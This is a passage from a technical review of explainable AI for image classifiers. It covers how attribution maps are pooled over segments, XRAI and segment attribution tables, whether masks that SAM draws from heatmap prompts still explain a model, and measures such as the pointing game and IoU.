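Let $A_i$ be the attribution score of pixel $i$ and $|s|$ the number of pixels in segment $s$. The three usual pooling rules are

$$\text{sum}(s) = \sum_{i \in s} A_i, \qquad \text{mean}(s) = \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i \in s} A_i, \qquad \text{share}(s) = \frac{\sum_{i \in s} A_i}{\sum_{\text{all } i} A_i}$$

Suppose a tiny photograph of 100 pixels shows a boat, water and sky, and the map's scores add up to 100 units.

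| Segment | Pixels | Sum | Share | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 20 | 40 | 40% | 2.0 |
| Water | 70 | 49 | 49% | 0.7 |
| Sky | 10 | 11 | 11% | 1.1 |

The water ranks first by sum and last by mean, and both rankings are valid. The sum measures how much credit falls on the water altogether, which matters to someone who suspects a shortcut. The mean measures how strong the credit is at a typical pixel, which helps in finding where the evidence is concentrated. The share gives the same ranking as a positive sum, but it makes photographs comparable when their maps have different totals. Adhikari and Mopuri (2024) use it for this reason in *Lost in Context* to divide attribution between an object and its surroundings. They also found that surroundings containing no information still received a non-trivial share, so a share above zero is weak evidence that a model uses the background.

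Adding up a pixel map's values within each region tends to give larger regions higher scores. Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, trained a network to recognise Alzheimer's disease in brain scans and pooled its attribution maps over the regions of a brain atlas. They made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and keeps the total the same at every layer. The summed scores were highly correlated with region size, and dividing by volume removed this effect. They also tried dividing each region's sum by the average for healthy people. This ratio was highest in parts of the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus, where the disease is known to do damage. But the ranking by ratio was the least stable when they changed a setting of LRP, probably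 because some of the healthy averages were close to zero.

Object size also distorts the mean. If the photographer moves closer and the boat fills 80 pixels but still contributes 40 units, its mean falls from 2.0 to 0.5. *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis* describes the same effect in brain scans, where a larger brain has less relevance at each point if the total is fixed, so comparisons between people need a correction.

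A segment's summed score has a clear meaning only if the pixel scores for the whole image add up to a known quantity. Integrated Gradients scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the photograph and its output for the baseline, so segments that cover the image without overlapping divide that difference among them. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that LRP and DeepLIFT also conserve a total. Grad-CAM doesn't, so a segment's sum on a Grad-CAM map can be compared with the rest of that map but not with the classifier's score.

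Even a meaningful total depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey use the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ with both inputs equal to 1. Integrated Gradients gives each input half the credit from a baseline of (0, 0), but gives all of it to $x_2$ from a baseline of (1, 0). If $x_1$ stood for the hull and $x_2$ for the water, changing the baseline from a picture with neither to one with only the hull would double the water's total.

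### When scores are negative

A negative score means that, according to the map, the pixel counted against the label. Positive and negative scores cancel in a sum or a mean, so a segment full of conflicting evidence can look the same as one with no evidence. Shares of the total can also stop making sense. If the boat's scores sum to 40, the water's to −30 and the sky's to 0, the total is 10 and the boat's share is 400%. When the total is close to zero, small changes in the scores can cause large changes in the shares, and a negative total reverses the shares' signs.

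One remedy is to set negative scores to zero before pooling. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) does this with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a sentence, then scales the remaining scores to add up to one and pools them by object. This predicted where people look while they listen to a sentence better than the tested alternatives that kept the negative scores. It doesn't show that negative scores are noise when the aim is to explain a classifier.

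Another remedy is to take absolute values before averaging. In a segment with five pixels at +3 and five at −3, the ordinary mean is 0, which measures the net support for the label. Setting negative scores to zero gives a mean of 1.5, which measures the support alone. Taking absolute values gives a mean of 3, which measures the amount of influence in either direction.

Kapishnikov and colleagues had a good reason to keep the signs. In their cat-and-dog example, adding the dog lowers the "cat" score from 1 to 0.6, so the scores of the dog's pixels should add up to about −0.4. With absolute values, the dog would look like a substantial reason for the answer "cat".

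### XRAI

Pooling an attribution map over regions goes back at least to XRAI, which Kapishnikov and colleagues built on Integrated Gradients four years before SAM. XRAI divides the image into regions with Felzenszwalb's algorithm, which groups similar neighbouring pixels. It does this six times, with settings that produce finer or coarser regions, to avoid depending on one division. Each division covers the whole image, so most pixels belong to about six candidate regions. XRAI drops regions smaller than 20 pixels. It expands the rest by 5 pixels because the scores on the two sides of a thin edge often belong together.

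The pixel scores come from Integrated Gradients with both a black and a white baseline. Using both treats dark and bright pixels equally, because a pixel of brightness $x$ between 0 and 1 is $x$ away from black and $1-x$ away from white, for a total distance of 1 at any brightness.

XRAI then builds up a selected area $M$, which is empty at first. In each round it calculates the gain of every remaining region $s$,

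$$g_s = \frac{\sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i}{|s \setminus M|}$$

which is the mean score of the pixels that the region would add. It selects the region with the highest gain and repeats the process until the selection covers the image or no regions remain. The order of selection is the ranking. In the experiments, Kapishnikov and colleagues used a variant that also counts the pixels already selected, though they note that the formula above can give better results.

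In the boat example, suppose a coarser division also includes a region containing the boat and 10 neighbouring water pixels, which hold 7 units in total. The boat alone has a gain of 2.0, the combined region has 47/30, or about 1.6, and the sky has 1.1, so XRAI selects the boat first. The combined region can now add only its water, with a gain of 0.7, so XRAI selects the sky next. Because XRAI subtracts what it has already selected, overlapping regions cause no contradiction, and SAM's nested masks could be used without first being flattened. Any pixels the masks didn't cover would remain unranked.

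Like the mean, XRAI ranks regions higher when their credit is concentrated, so the sky, with 11 units of credit, ranks above the water, with 49. A user who displays only the top 20% of the area will see only the boat, even though the water has almost half the total credit.

To test XRAI, Kapishnikov and colleagues blurred ImageNet photographs and sharpened the regions in order of rank. They recorded how often the classifier was right and how much of its original score for the label returned. They plotted these results against the compressed file size instead of the sharpened area, because a few pixels along an edge can hold more information than a large patch of plain fur. The table shows the areas under the curves (higher is better).

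| Method | ResNet-50, label score | ResNet-50, accuracy | Inception, label score | Inception, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| Integrated Gradients, black and white baselines | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| Random ranking | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.278 | 0.401 |

XRAI uses the same kind of pixel scores as the version of Integrated Gradients in the table, so its large lead over that version comes from its use of regions. Its lead over Grad-CAM is tiny, and Grad-CAM scores better in one of the four comparisons. XRAI and Grad-CAM both highlight compact areas, and the classifiers may have recognised sharp patches more easily than scattered sharp dots, whatever evidence they had used on the original photographs.

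XRAI has performed reasonably well since then. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) compared seven methods on 500 skin images by how well their highlighted regions matched lesion outlines. Averaged over many thresholds, the scores were 0.184 for XRAI, 0.141 for LIME and 0.061 for plain Integrated Gradients. The plain version used only a black baseline, so pooling may not explain all of the difference between it and XRAI. Google Cloud's documentation recommends XRAI for natural, high-contrast images and Integrated Gradients for X-rays and the like.

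### Segment Attribution Tables

XRAI doesn't name its regions, so a user has to look through the photographs one by one to learn what a classifier relies on in general. If the segments are named, software can average the scores for "eyes" or "water" over a whole collection.

*Global Saliency* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2019) scored a single feature, the ink that doctors draw on skin to mark a biopsy site. The researchers trained a small segmentation network to find the ink, then averaged the attribution scores inside its masks. The averages were related to the classifier's behaviour. For most conditions, accuracy fell as the researchers included images with more attribution on the ink. For melanomas and seborrheic keratoses (harmless growths), accuracy rose, as expected if the classifier treated ink as a sign of either condition. The classifier also kept its prediction for 52% of the images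 when the researchers replaced everything except the ink with a uniform colour.

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, extended the idea to many segments at once. They point out that a score of 15 for ink is hard to interpret without the score for the lesion. Their Segment Attribution Table has one row for each named segment in an image, with its mean attribution, rank, size and position. They average the scores within a segment before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative scores cancel, but a segment that strongly opposes the label ranks as high as one that supports it just as strongly.

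There are two ways to combine the tables from different images. Relative aggregation averages a segment's score over the images that contain it, while absolute aggregation averages it over all images, counting the score as zero where the segment is missing. If a watermark appears in 20 of 100 photographs with a mean score of 5, its relative score is 5 and its absolute score is 1. Relative aggregation is therefore better for finding a rare shortcut, and absolute aggregation is better for judging how much the shortcut matters across the collection.

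Hinns and Martens first explained the predictions of VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, on 100 photographs each of Chihuahuas, fire engines and zebras. They asked ChatGPT for twelve characteristic parts of each class, edited the lists, and used DINO-X, a text-prompted segmenter, to find the parts. For Chihuahuas, parts of the face ranked highest, with the eyes first. Six attribution methods largely agreed on the order, but Hinns and Martens warn that this agreement can be misleading. They used absolute aggregation, which ranks a missing segment last, so parts that DINO-X often found tended to rank high under every method.

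They then looked for shortcuts in Biased Action Recognition, a dataset whose training photographs show each activity in one setting, such as climbing on rock walls and diving underwater. They trained one network on these photographs and another on a more varied mixture, and compared the two on climbing, diving and fishing. The person was the most important segment in only one of the six combinations of network and activity. Rock, water and other parts of the setting often ranked higher. The network with more varied training gave the person more weight in all three activities, and generally gave the setting less.

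In the most informative experiment, Hinns and Martens planted a shortcut themselves. They trained networks to tell horses from zebras, with a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra photographs. They then explained every network on the same test photographs, all of which had watermarks. The watermark clearly stood out in the tables once about 15% of the zebras in training had one. The shortcut was hard to detect from accuracy at that stage. Even at 25%, accuracy on clean and watermarked test photographs differed by only 3.6 percentage points. At the extreme, the difference reached 50 points because the network called every animal without a watermark a horse. A tendency of attribution maps to highlight sharp lettering can't explain the result, because only the training differed between networks.

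But the researchers knew to look for a watermark, and had replaced "neck" with "watermark" in the list of segments. Someone who didn't suspect a watermark might not have listed it, and the table would then have had no row for it. Hinns and Martens criticise Global Saliency for depending on prior knowledge of the feature. Their tables still depend on this knowledge, though less, because a list can include many candidates. The tables also depend on the segmenter finding and naming each segment correctly.

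*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes OSCAR, a method that scores image regions without naming the objects in them. OSCAR divides every image into the same fixed regions, ranks the regions by mean attribution, and takes each region's median rank over the dataset. It does this for a classifier suspected of using a shortcut, a second classifier trained on balanced data, and a third network trained to predict a sensitive attribute such as sex. If the suspect classifier's ranking resembles the attribute network's ranking more than the balanced classifier's ranking can account for, the suspect classifier may be using the attribute as a shortcut.

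On photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, this adjusted correlation was between 0.96 and 0.97 for a ResNet-50. Using squares or superpixels as the regions made almost no difference. The correlation fell as Achara and colleagues made the training data more balanced. OSCAR can therefore pick up cues that nobody can see or name, but it needs images that line up, such as faces or brain scans, so it would not suit a watermark that moves from corner to corner.

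### What pooling loses

Giving a segment a single score discards the position of the evidence inside it. A cat with all its attribution on the ears gets the same score as a cat with the attribution spread evenly over its fur. Smaller segments restore some of this detail, but only if the segmenter separates the right parts.

Cancellation between positive and negative scores is useful when the scores are noisy. In a photograph of a balloon, Kapishnikov and colleagues found areas with high pixel scores that disappeared from XRAI's result because the scores summed to nearly zero. But real evidence can cancel too. If a dog's ears count towards "boxer" and its coat counts against it, a segment covering the whole dog may score close to zero, although the classifier used both parts.

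Evidence on a boundary is harder to assign. In a Grad-CAM map made from a 14-by-14 grid, each value covers about 16 by 16 pixels of a standard 224-pixel input, so a value at the waterline counts toward both the hull and the water. In gradient maps, high values often lie along the edges themselves, where a mask drawn slightly too tight can miss them. To avoid this, XRAI expands its regions by 5 pixels, Hinns and Martens expand theirs by 2, and Shankar and colleagues add a margin of one image patch.

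These margins affect small segments most. Adding 2 pixels on every side turns a 10-by-10 square into a 14-by-14 square with almost twice the area, while a 100-by-100 square grows by only 8%. If the margin contains little attribution, the small segment's mean falls by nearly half. If the margin contains attribution from a neighbouring segment, the small segment's score includes it. Expanded segments also overlap, so their sums can add up to more than the model's output.

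### What pooling gains in stability

In return, pooled scores vary less from one trained network to the next. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, studied this by averaging gradient maps within superpixels. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference at pixel $i$ between a network's actual map and the map that unlimited training data would give. If both maps are averaged within groups of pixels $S$, the total squared difference falls by

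$$\sum_S |S| \cdot \mathrm{Var}(\delta_i : i \in S)$$

For a group of two pixels with differences of 3 and −1, the sum of squares is $9 + 1 = 10$. Averaging makes both differences 1, which lowers the sum of squares to 2. The reduction of 8 equals the group size, 2, times the variance, 4.

Since a variance is never negative, averaging can't increase the difference. However, this holds for any grouping, even a random one, and treating the whole image as a single group would give a very stable map with the same score at every pixel. The proof also doesn't show that averaging brings the scores closer to the correct score for each pixel, because it compares one averaged map with another.

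Gong and colleagues tested stability by training networks on separate parts of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and by comparing two ready-made ImageNet networks of the same design. Averaging within superpixels made the maps from different networks considerably more alike. Some of this similarity was probably automatic, because the maps shared the same superpixel outlines. The averaged maps were also more stable than those of XRAI, which merges regions in an order that depends on the scores. This stability matters most to someone using the maps to learn about a disease or an animal. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that someone debugging a particular network may need to explain how it differs from another.

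The effect on faithfulness was mixed. On 200 ImageNet photographs, averaging plain gradients within superpixels raised the insertion score from 54.2 to 62.9 and left deletion almost unchanged, at 13.8 compared with 14.0. For Integrated Gradients, insertion improved from 60.5 to 64.4, but deletion worsened from 11.3 to 13.4. The shape of the groups mattered a great deal, since with plain gradients and the same number of groups, deletion was much worse for square patches (21.4) and random groups (23.0) than for superpixels.

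Dividing each photograph into 1,000 to 2,000 superpixels gave the best balance between stability and faithfulness, and very large superpixels harmed both. Gong and colleagues' results therefore support light smoothing within small patches of similar colour. They are much weaker evidence for giving a whole boat one score, because SAM's masks are far fewer and larger than these superpixels.

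## If a heatmap prompts the segmenter, does the resulting mask still explain the model?

When researchers pool a heatmap, the segmenter draws regions without using the map, and researchers then rank those regions by the map's pixel scores. When they prompt with the map instead, its strongest points become clicks, SAM draws a region around them, and the pixel scores are not used again. The result is a clean outline of an eagle or a dog, but it is less clear how much that outline still depends on the classifier, because SAM received only the photograph and a few points.

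### From peaks to an outline

*A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used an early version of the procedure with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. Its method, CLIP Surgery, maps where the picture matches a word such as "dog". Every point that scores above 0.8 becomes a foreground point, and an equal number of the lowest-scoring points become background points, which mark what SAM should leave out. The aim was to save people from clicking on points themselves, so the mask didn't need to explain CLIP. *WeakSAM* (2024), which also uses the procedure for recognition, takes the peaks of several maps and drops any that are weak or close to a stronger one.

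SAM can't correct for a point placed on the wrong region. CLIP's unmodified maps tend to score the background higher than the object, by about 20 percentage points on average for one version of CLIP on Pascal VOC, a standard collection of photographs with outlined objects. When SAM was prompted with points from each kind of map, the masks from CLIP Surgery matched the labelled objects more than three times as well as those from the unmodified maps. So a mask keeps some information from the map, namely which object the points landed on.

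A variant of the procedure picks from masks that SAM has already made. Chen, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything Model (SAM) Enhances Pseudo-Labels for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, wanted to train segmentation models from photographs that have labels but no outlines. For a highlighted region $P$ and a SAM mask $S$, they keep the mask if

$$\frac{|S \cap P|}{|S|} > 0.5 \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{|S \cap P|}{|P|} > 0.85$$

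The first condition keeps masks that the highlighted region mostly covers. The second keeps a whole object when the map highlights only part of it. On Pascal VOC, this raised the overlap with the true outlines by an average of 5.33 points across existing methods.

Highlighted background is an error for their purpose, and the rule is meant to remove it, but in an explanation it may be the main finding. Suppose the highlighted region in the tiny photograph, which has 20 boat pixels and 70 water pixels, contains 15 of each. The region covers 75% of the boat, so the rule keeps the boat's mask. The region covers only 21% of the water, and the water's mask contains only half of the region, so the rule removes that mask. The final mask shows the complete boat and no water, although half of the highlighted pixels were water.

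Chen and colleagues also report that adding SAM's masks can make the result worse when the map highlights the wrong object. In one photograph, SAM returned a mask covering both the boat and the sea. Their rule tends to favour large masks, so it could label the sea as boat.

### VALE

*VALE* (Natarajan and Nambiar, 2024) prompts SAM to explain a classifier's prediction, and adds a written description. It computes SHAP values for the prediction, gives SAM the single point with the highest value, and keeps whichever of SAM's three masks has the highest confidence score. A vision-language model, which writes text about pictures, then receives the cut-out object and an instruction to explain it.

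In their main example, the classifier, a DenseNet121, labels a photograph "bald eagle". The highest SHAP value lies on the bird, and SAM outlines the bird with a confidence of 93.2%. The language model's text describes a white head and tail, a brown body and extended talons. It also describes the eagle as in mid-flight, whereas a human description written for comparison says the talons are resting on something. Natarajan and Nambiar attribute the difference to the missing background, since the language model received only the cut-out.

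The instruction to the language model includes the classifier's label. On BLEU, which measures word overlap with the human description, the best of the five language models tested scored 0.163 without the label and 0.267 with "bald eagle" in the instruction. The classifier therefore contributes a label and the position of one pixel. The text mentions the white head because it was visible in the language model's input and the instruction named a bald eagle. The DenseNet may also have used the white head, but the text is not evidence that it did.

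Natarajan and Nambiar's way of choosing SHAP's evaluation limit also has a problem. They judged limits of 100 and 200 inadequate because the top point fell outside the eagle, while at 300, 500 and 1,000 it fell on the eagle. Their choice of 1,000 is reasonable, since more evaluations usually give better Shapley estimates. But if the classifier had learned to recognise eagles by the sky, their test would also reject a setting that correctly put the top point on the sky.

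The VALE paper also tests its method on sonar images of ships, aircraft and bare seafloor, using the top two points because the images are poor. Telling the language model to describe the object and "ignore the background" raised the BLEU score for ships from 0.057 to 0.270. But the model would describe the hull in the same way even if the classifier had recognised the wreck by the texture of the surrounding seabed.

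### A mask almost as good as full supervision

*Rethinking Explainer Trust* (Somani and Prasad, 2025) reports the most impressive numbers for prompting. It explains a ResNet-50 with several methods, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, and fuses the maps into one. A map gets more weight if it overlaps with the fusion so far, if its scores are concentrated, and if its distribution diverges little. This favours consensus, so if only one map showed that the model relied on a shortcut, that map would count for less.

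The fused map then supplies points for SAM 2. The lowest 10% of pixels become background points. The foreground points come from the "top-85%" of pixels, which presumably means those above the 85th percentile. Somani and Prasad did not train or adjust SAM 2 for the task. On Pascal VOC the masks had a mean IoU of 78.4, compared with 79.4 for DeepLabV3+, a segmentation model trained on hand-drawn outlines.

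Somani and Prasad write that this result "hinged on SAM's ability to correct and extend the noisy cues" and not on the quality of the attribution maps. Masks from a single method's map were much worse. Fusing the maps added at least 5 points over the best single method, which they take as evidence that SAM 2 wasn't solely responsible for the result. Both observations fit the idea that the maps supply a location and SAM 2 supplies the shape.

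In the paper's comparison of explanation methods, the fused map has an IoU of 0.78 with the true objects on Pascal VOC, practically the same as the final masks. If that score was measured before SAM 2 refined the map, the refinement added almost nothing on this dataset. More likely, the score already includes that refinement, although the comparison is labelled as one between explanation maps and objects.

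Either way, the score of 78.4 measures how well the masks fit hand-drawn objects. The ResNet-50 could have used half of each object, or the object and its surroundings, and a segmenter that completes objects would still score well. Somani and Prasad point out that if a classifier's map highlights water for boats, a segmentation model trained on that map may learn to label water as "boat". Using SAM 2 to correct the map so that it covers the boat helps the segmentation model, but it also removes evidence that the classifier may rely on water, which someone auditing the classifier would need.

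Some direct evidence suggests that an object's outline differs from the region that best supports a prediction. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) trains a classifier together with a network that produces masks for the task. These learned masks supported the classifier's predictions better than SAM's masks did. Using SAM's masks as the target for the classifier's attribution maps during training improved performance over having no target, but using the learned masks improved it more.

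### SAM-Sode and the activations at the corners

Tan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *SAM-Sode*, explain a detector that finds tiny bacteria against a background of electronic circuitry. Attribution maps are especially awkward here. Integrated Gradients gives scattered dots, and Grad-CAM's coarse grid, once stretched, covers the detector's whole box. SAM-Sode cleans up such maps in three steps:

1. Each attribution point becomes a separate prompt for SAM 3, together with the box that the detector predicted.
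2. SAM 3 processes ten random crops around the box, each 20 times the area of the target. Only the area common to all ten results counts as the mask.
3. Each mask gets two scores, and the software discards the attribution point if either score is too low.

The first score is the IoU between a box drawn tightly around the mask and the box that a person drew around the bacterium. The second measures how strongly the mask contrasts with the rest of the human-drawn box:

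$$\text{MaskScore} = \frac{(\mu_{\text{core}} - \mu_{\text{bg}})^2}{\sigma^2_{\text{core}} + \sigma^2_{\text{bg}} + \lambda \cdot \text{Area}_{\text{overflow}}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the image's pixel values inside the mask (core) and in the rest of the box (bg), and the last term penalises any part of the mask outside the box. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, with means of 0.3 and 0.6 and variances of 0.01 each, a mask that stays inside the box scores $0.09/0.02 = 4.5$. After rescaling both scores for each bacterium separately, Tan and colleagues keep the points that score above 0.4 on contrast and above 0.3 on overlap.

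Neither score uses the detector's output. They measure whether a point leads SAM 3 to a distinct object in the right place, so they test the mask. Both also need a human-drawn box, so the filter as described can't run on unlabelled images.

*Segment Anything Model for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) found that boxes were clearly better than points as prompts for the original SAM. If the same is true of SAM 3, the detector's box may determine most of the mask and the attribution points may change little. Running SAM 3 with the box alone would show how much the points add.

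The evidence that SAM-Sode improves explanations is a figure showing example maps before and after filtering. The filtered maps look better, with points that follow the contours of the bacteria. Tan and colleagues don't report a deletion test or any other measurement of whether the remaining points matter more to the detector than the discarded ones.

In several Grad-CAM maps, the filter removes strong activations at the corners of the box, which the paper calls false signals. This may be correct, since stretching a coarse grid can produce odd values at the edges, and a corner seldom contains any of the bacterium. But a detector also has to predict where the box ends, and the background at the corners could help with that. It might also have learned that bacteria tend to lie beside certain circuit lines. Such a shortcut would be expected to appear in areas without bacteria, so an activation's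 position in a corner can't show that it is false.

Two tests on the detector could help settle this. One is to replace the corner pixels with nearby background and see whether the confidence for that box changes more than it does after the same edit elsewhere. The other is to check whether the heatmap still highlights the corners when the detector's weights are random. If it does, the cause is probably the method or the network's design, and discarding the corners would be justified.

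### Two classifiers and one dog

Suppose two classifiers both label a photograph "dog", but the first relies on the head and the second on the body. An attribution method shows this correctly, with the first map peaking between the eyes and the second on the flank. If SAM returns the whole dog when prompted with either peak, the two explanations become identical. Better maps wouldn't help, because the maps already showed the difference and the segmenter removed it. No later step that uses only the mask can recover it.

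SAM's design makes this outcome likely. According to *Segment Anything*, the candidate masks for a point on part of an object include the whole object, so either point can produce a mask of the whole dog. VALE would choose between the candidates by SAM's confidence in the outline. If the dog stands out against a lawn and its head merges into its neck, the whole-dog mask may score highest for both points, whichever part the classifier relied on.

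The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. On overhead images of objects such as buildings and solar panels, *Segment anything, from space?* (2023) found that SAM was relatively insensitive to whether a point was central or random. Quesada, Fowler and colleagues (2024) found much more variation in *Benchmarking Human and Automated Prompting in the Segment Anything Model*. They placed several points inside an object's true outline in different ways, added background points, and measured the IoU between SAM's mask and the true outline.

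| Placement of points | Dog | Bus | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by people | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Cluster centres | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Random | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Far apart | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

Point placement matters less for a stop sign, which is flat and simple, than for a dog or a bus. The choice of background points had little effect. Replacing the automatic background points with ones people chose lowered the scores by 2.4% on average, while replacing the foreground points in the same way raised them by 36.3%.

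Different points on a dog can therefore lead to different masks. Somani and Prasad also show a bird for which four attribution maps led SAM 2 to four clearly different masks. These examples weaken the claim that the two-classifier argument always holds, but I don't think they make the mask a much better explanation.

The experiment by Quesada and colleagues involved no classifier, and the masks differed only because the points did. Two heatmaps that show the same evidence but peak a short distance apart could therefore produce different masks. Neither identical nor different masks show whether two classifiers use the same evidence.

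### Showing the raw map as well

A defender of prompting could reply that the mask is only meant to show which object lies under the heatmap's peak, and that the evidence is in the raw heatmap, which the user sees next to the mask. On this view, the two dog classifiers are not a problem, because their heatmaps still differ.

That is a fair defence of the modest claim that the highest-scoring point lies on the dog. The claim is true of both classifiers, and it would be useful to someone who suspects that the point should be on the lawn. But it is much weaker than the claim that the classifier used the dog, and a caption would have to distinguish the two.

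Even the modest version can mislead when the evidence is spread out. In the tiny photograph from the discussion of pooling, the water had 49 units of credit and the boat had 40, but the boat's credit was concentrated in far fewer pixels. The pixel with the most credit would probably be on the boat, so a method like VALE would outline the boat and omit the water. Printing each segment's share of the total credit beside the mask would fix this, and it requires only one extra sum per segment.

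The published systems also don't all show the original map. VALE displays the SHAP map, but its language model receives only the cut-out, so the written explanation can't cover anything outside the mask. SAM-Sode outputs the filtered map, without the discarded points. When a blurry map and a crisp outline appear side by side, many readers will probably remember the outline.

### Repeating the procedure with a randomised classifier

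A simple control would show how much a mask depends on what the classifier has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised it for raw attribution maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and made a new map at each stage. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

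The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't need a classifier. With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the scores were scrambled, but the shape of a bird was still visible after several layers were randomized. Researchers still use the weight test. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new image classifier.

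For prompting, the control would run the whole procedure twice on each photograph, once with the trained classifier and once with a randomised copy, and measure the IoU between the two masks. The label, thresholds and SAM settings would stay the same. A heatmap can pass the test of Adebayo and colleagues while the mask fails this one, because SAM will draw a tidy outline around a meaningless peak. If the masks match but the raw maps differ, SAM removed the difference. If the raw maps also match, the problem arose before the segmentation step.

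The masks will sometimes match by chance. Suppose the dog fills 40% of the photograph and SAM returns the whole dog for any point on it. A randomly placed peak then produces the dog mask 40% of the time. If the trained classifier's peak produces it in 45% of such photographs, the masks are weak evidence of what the classifier has learned. A rate of 95% would show that training had moved the peak onto the dog, but not which part of the dog mattered. Peaks from a randomised network may also favour edges or the centre, so researchers have to measure how often they land on the dog, preferably using several sets of random weights.

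*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) describes sensitivity to the model's weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) adds that a method can fail a randomization check for reasons other than ignoring the model. A failed control would therefore be a reason to distrust the mask as evidence, but it wouldn't prove that the heatmap that prompted it was wrong.

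The randomisation test would need a small change for SAM-Sode, because a randomised detector won't predict a sensible box. The trained detector's box could stay fixed while the attribution points come from the randomised detector. If SAM 3 still outlines the same bacterium, the mask depends on the box rather than the attribution points. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied randomisation tests to detectors' raw maps. The papers on VALE, SAM-Sode and the Pascal VOC refinement don't report such a control for their masks.

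Two trained classifiers known to use different evidence would make a harder test. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) provides such a pair, trained on the same images of objects placed in scenes. One classifier learned to name the object and the other the scene. When the researchers removed the objects, the object classifier fell to chance and the scene classifier lost no accuracy. When they greyed out the scenes, the reverse happened. They used the pair to test whether attribution methods give the object more credit in the object classifier than in the scene classifier. The same pair could test prompting. If SAM outlined a dog for both classifiers, the mask would be wrong about the scene classifier, which did just as well without the dog.

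## How can one measure whether a highlighted region matches an object?

Researchers can also leave an explanation unchanged and compare its attribution map with a segmentation model's outline of an object. A match can mean that the highlighted region lies on the object, that it fills the object, or that its edges follow the object's edges, and each of these needs its own measures. For example, a small dot on a boat's hull lies on the boat without filling it, while a loose blob that extends past the boat fills it but doesn't follow its edges.

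In the formulas below, $O$ is the set of pixels in the object's mask, $R$ is the highlighted region, and vertical bars count pixels.

### Is the evidence on the object?

The simplest test is the pointing game, from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). Software finds the single highest-scoring pixel in a map made for a label such as "boat". If that pixel lies on any boat in the photograph, the map scores a hit, and otherwise a miss:

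$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

The final score is the average over all categories. The original experiments enlarged each object by a margin of 15 pixels, because some of the maps were only 7 cells across before they were upscaled and couldn't place a peak precisely. This margin makes small objects much easier to hit. For example, a 10-by-10-pixel object becomes a 40-by-40 target with 16 times the area.

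The pointing game needs no threshold, but *CAMERAS* (2021) points out that it ignores everything except the peak. A map that peaks on the boat but places most of its attribution on the water still counts as a hit. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a stricter version, which keeps just enough of the top pixels to account for a given percentage of the total attribution. Researchers repeat the test for many percentages and report the area under the resulting curve.

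One can also use every pixel and measure the share of attribution inside the mask, as in pooling. When used to test maps, this share is called the "energy-based pointing game". *SUNY* (2023) calculates it with a box around the object instead of a mask, so if the object is a boat, any water in the corners of the box counts as part of the boat.

Suppose a boat covers 20 of a photograph's 100 pixels and receives 40% of the attribution. A map with the same score everywhere would put 20% on the boat, so this map puts twice as much there as an uninformative one. The 40% would be hard to interpret without the boat's size.

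A map can have a high share without covering the object. If all the credit falls on one pixel of the boat's flag, the share is 100%. For this reason, Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, treat the share as a secondary measure. Rashid and colleagues left it out of their tests of Shapley-based maps because it doesn't work well with negative scores.

### Does the region fill the object?

Coverage is the share of the object that is highlighted. Spill is the share of the highlighted region that lies outside the object. IoU penalises both kinds of error at once:

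$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|R \cap O|}{|O|}, \qquad \text{spill} = \frac{|R \setminus O|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|R \cap O|}{|R \cup O|}$$

Suppose the highlighted region also has 20 pixels, of which 12 lie on the boat. Coverage is 12/20, or 0.6, and spill is 8/20, or 0.4. The region and the boat together occupy 20 + 20 − 12 = 28 pixels, so the IoU is 12/28, or 0.43.

Whether an IoU of 0.43 is good depends partly on the score that random highlighting would get. If the 20 highlighted pixels were scattered at random, about 4 would land on the boat, since it covers a fifth of the image, and the IoU would be about 4/36, or 0.11. With a boat of 80 pixels and 80 randomly scattered pixels, the expected overlap is 64 pixels and the IoU is about 64/96, or 0.67. A random region can therefore score higher on a large object than a fairly good region does on a small one.

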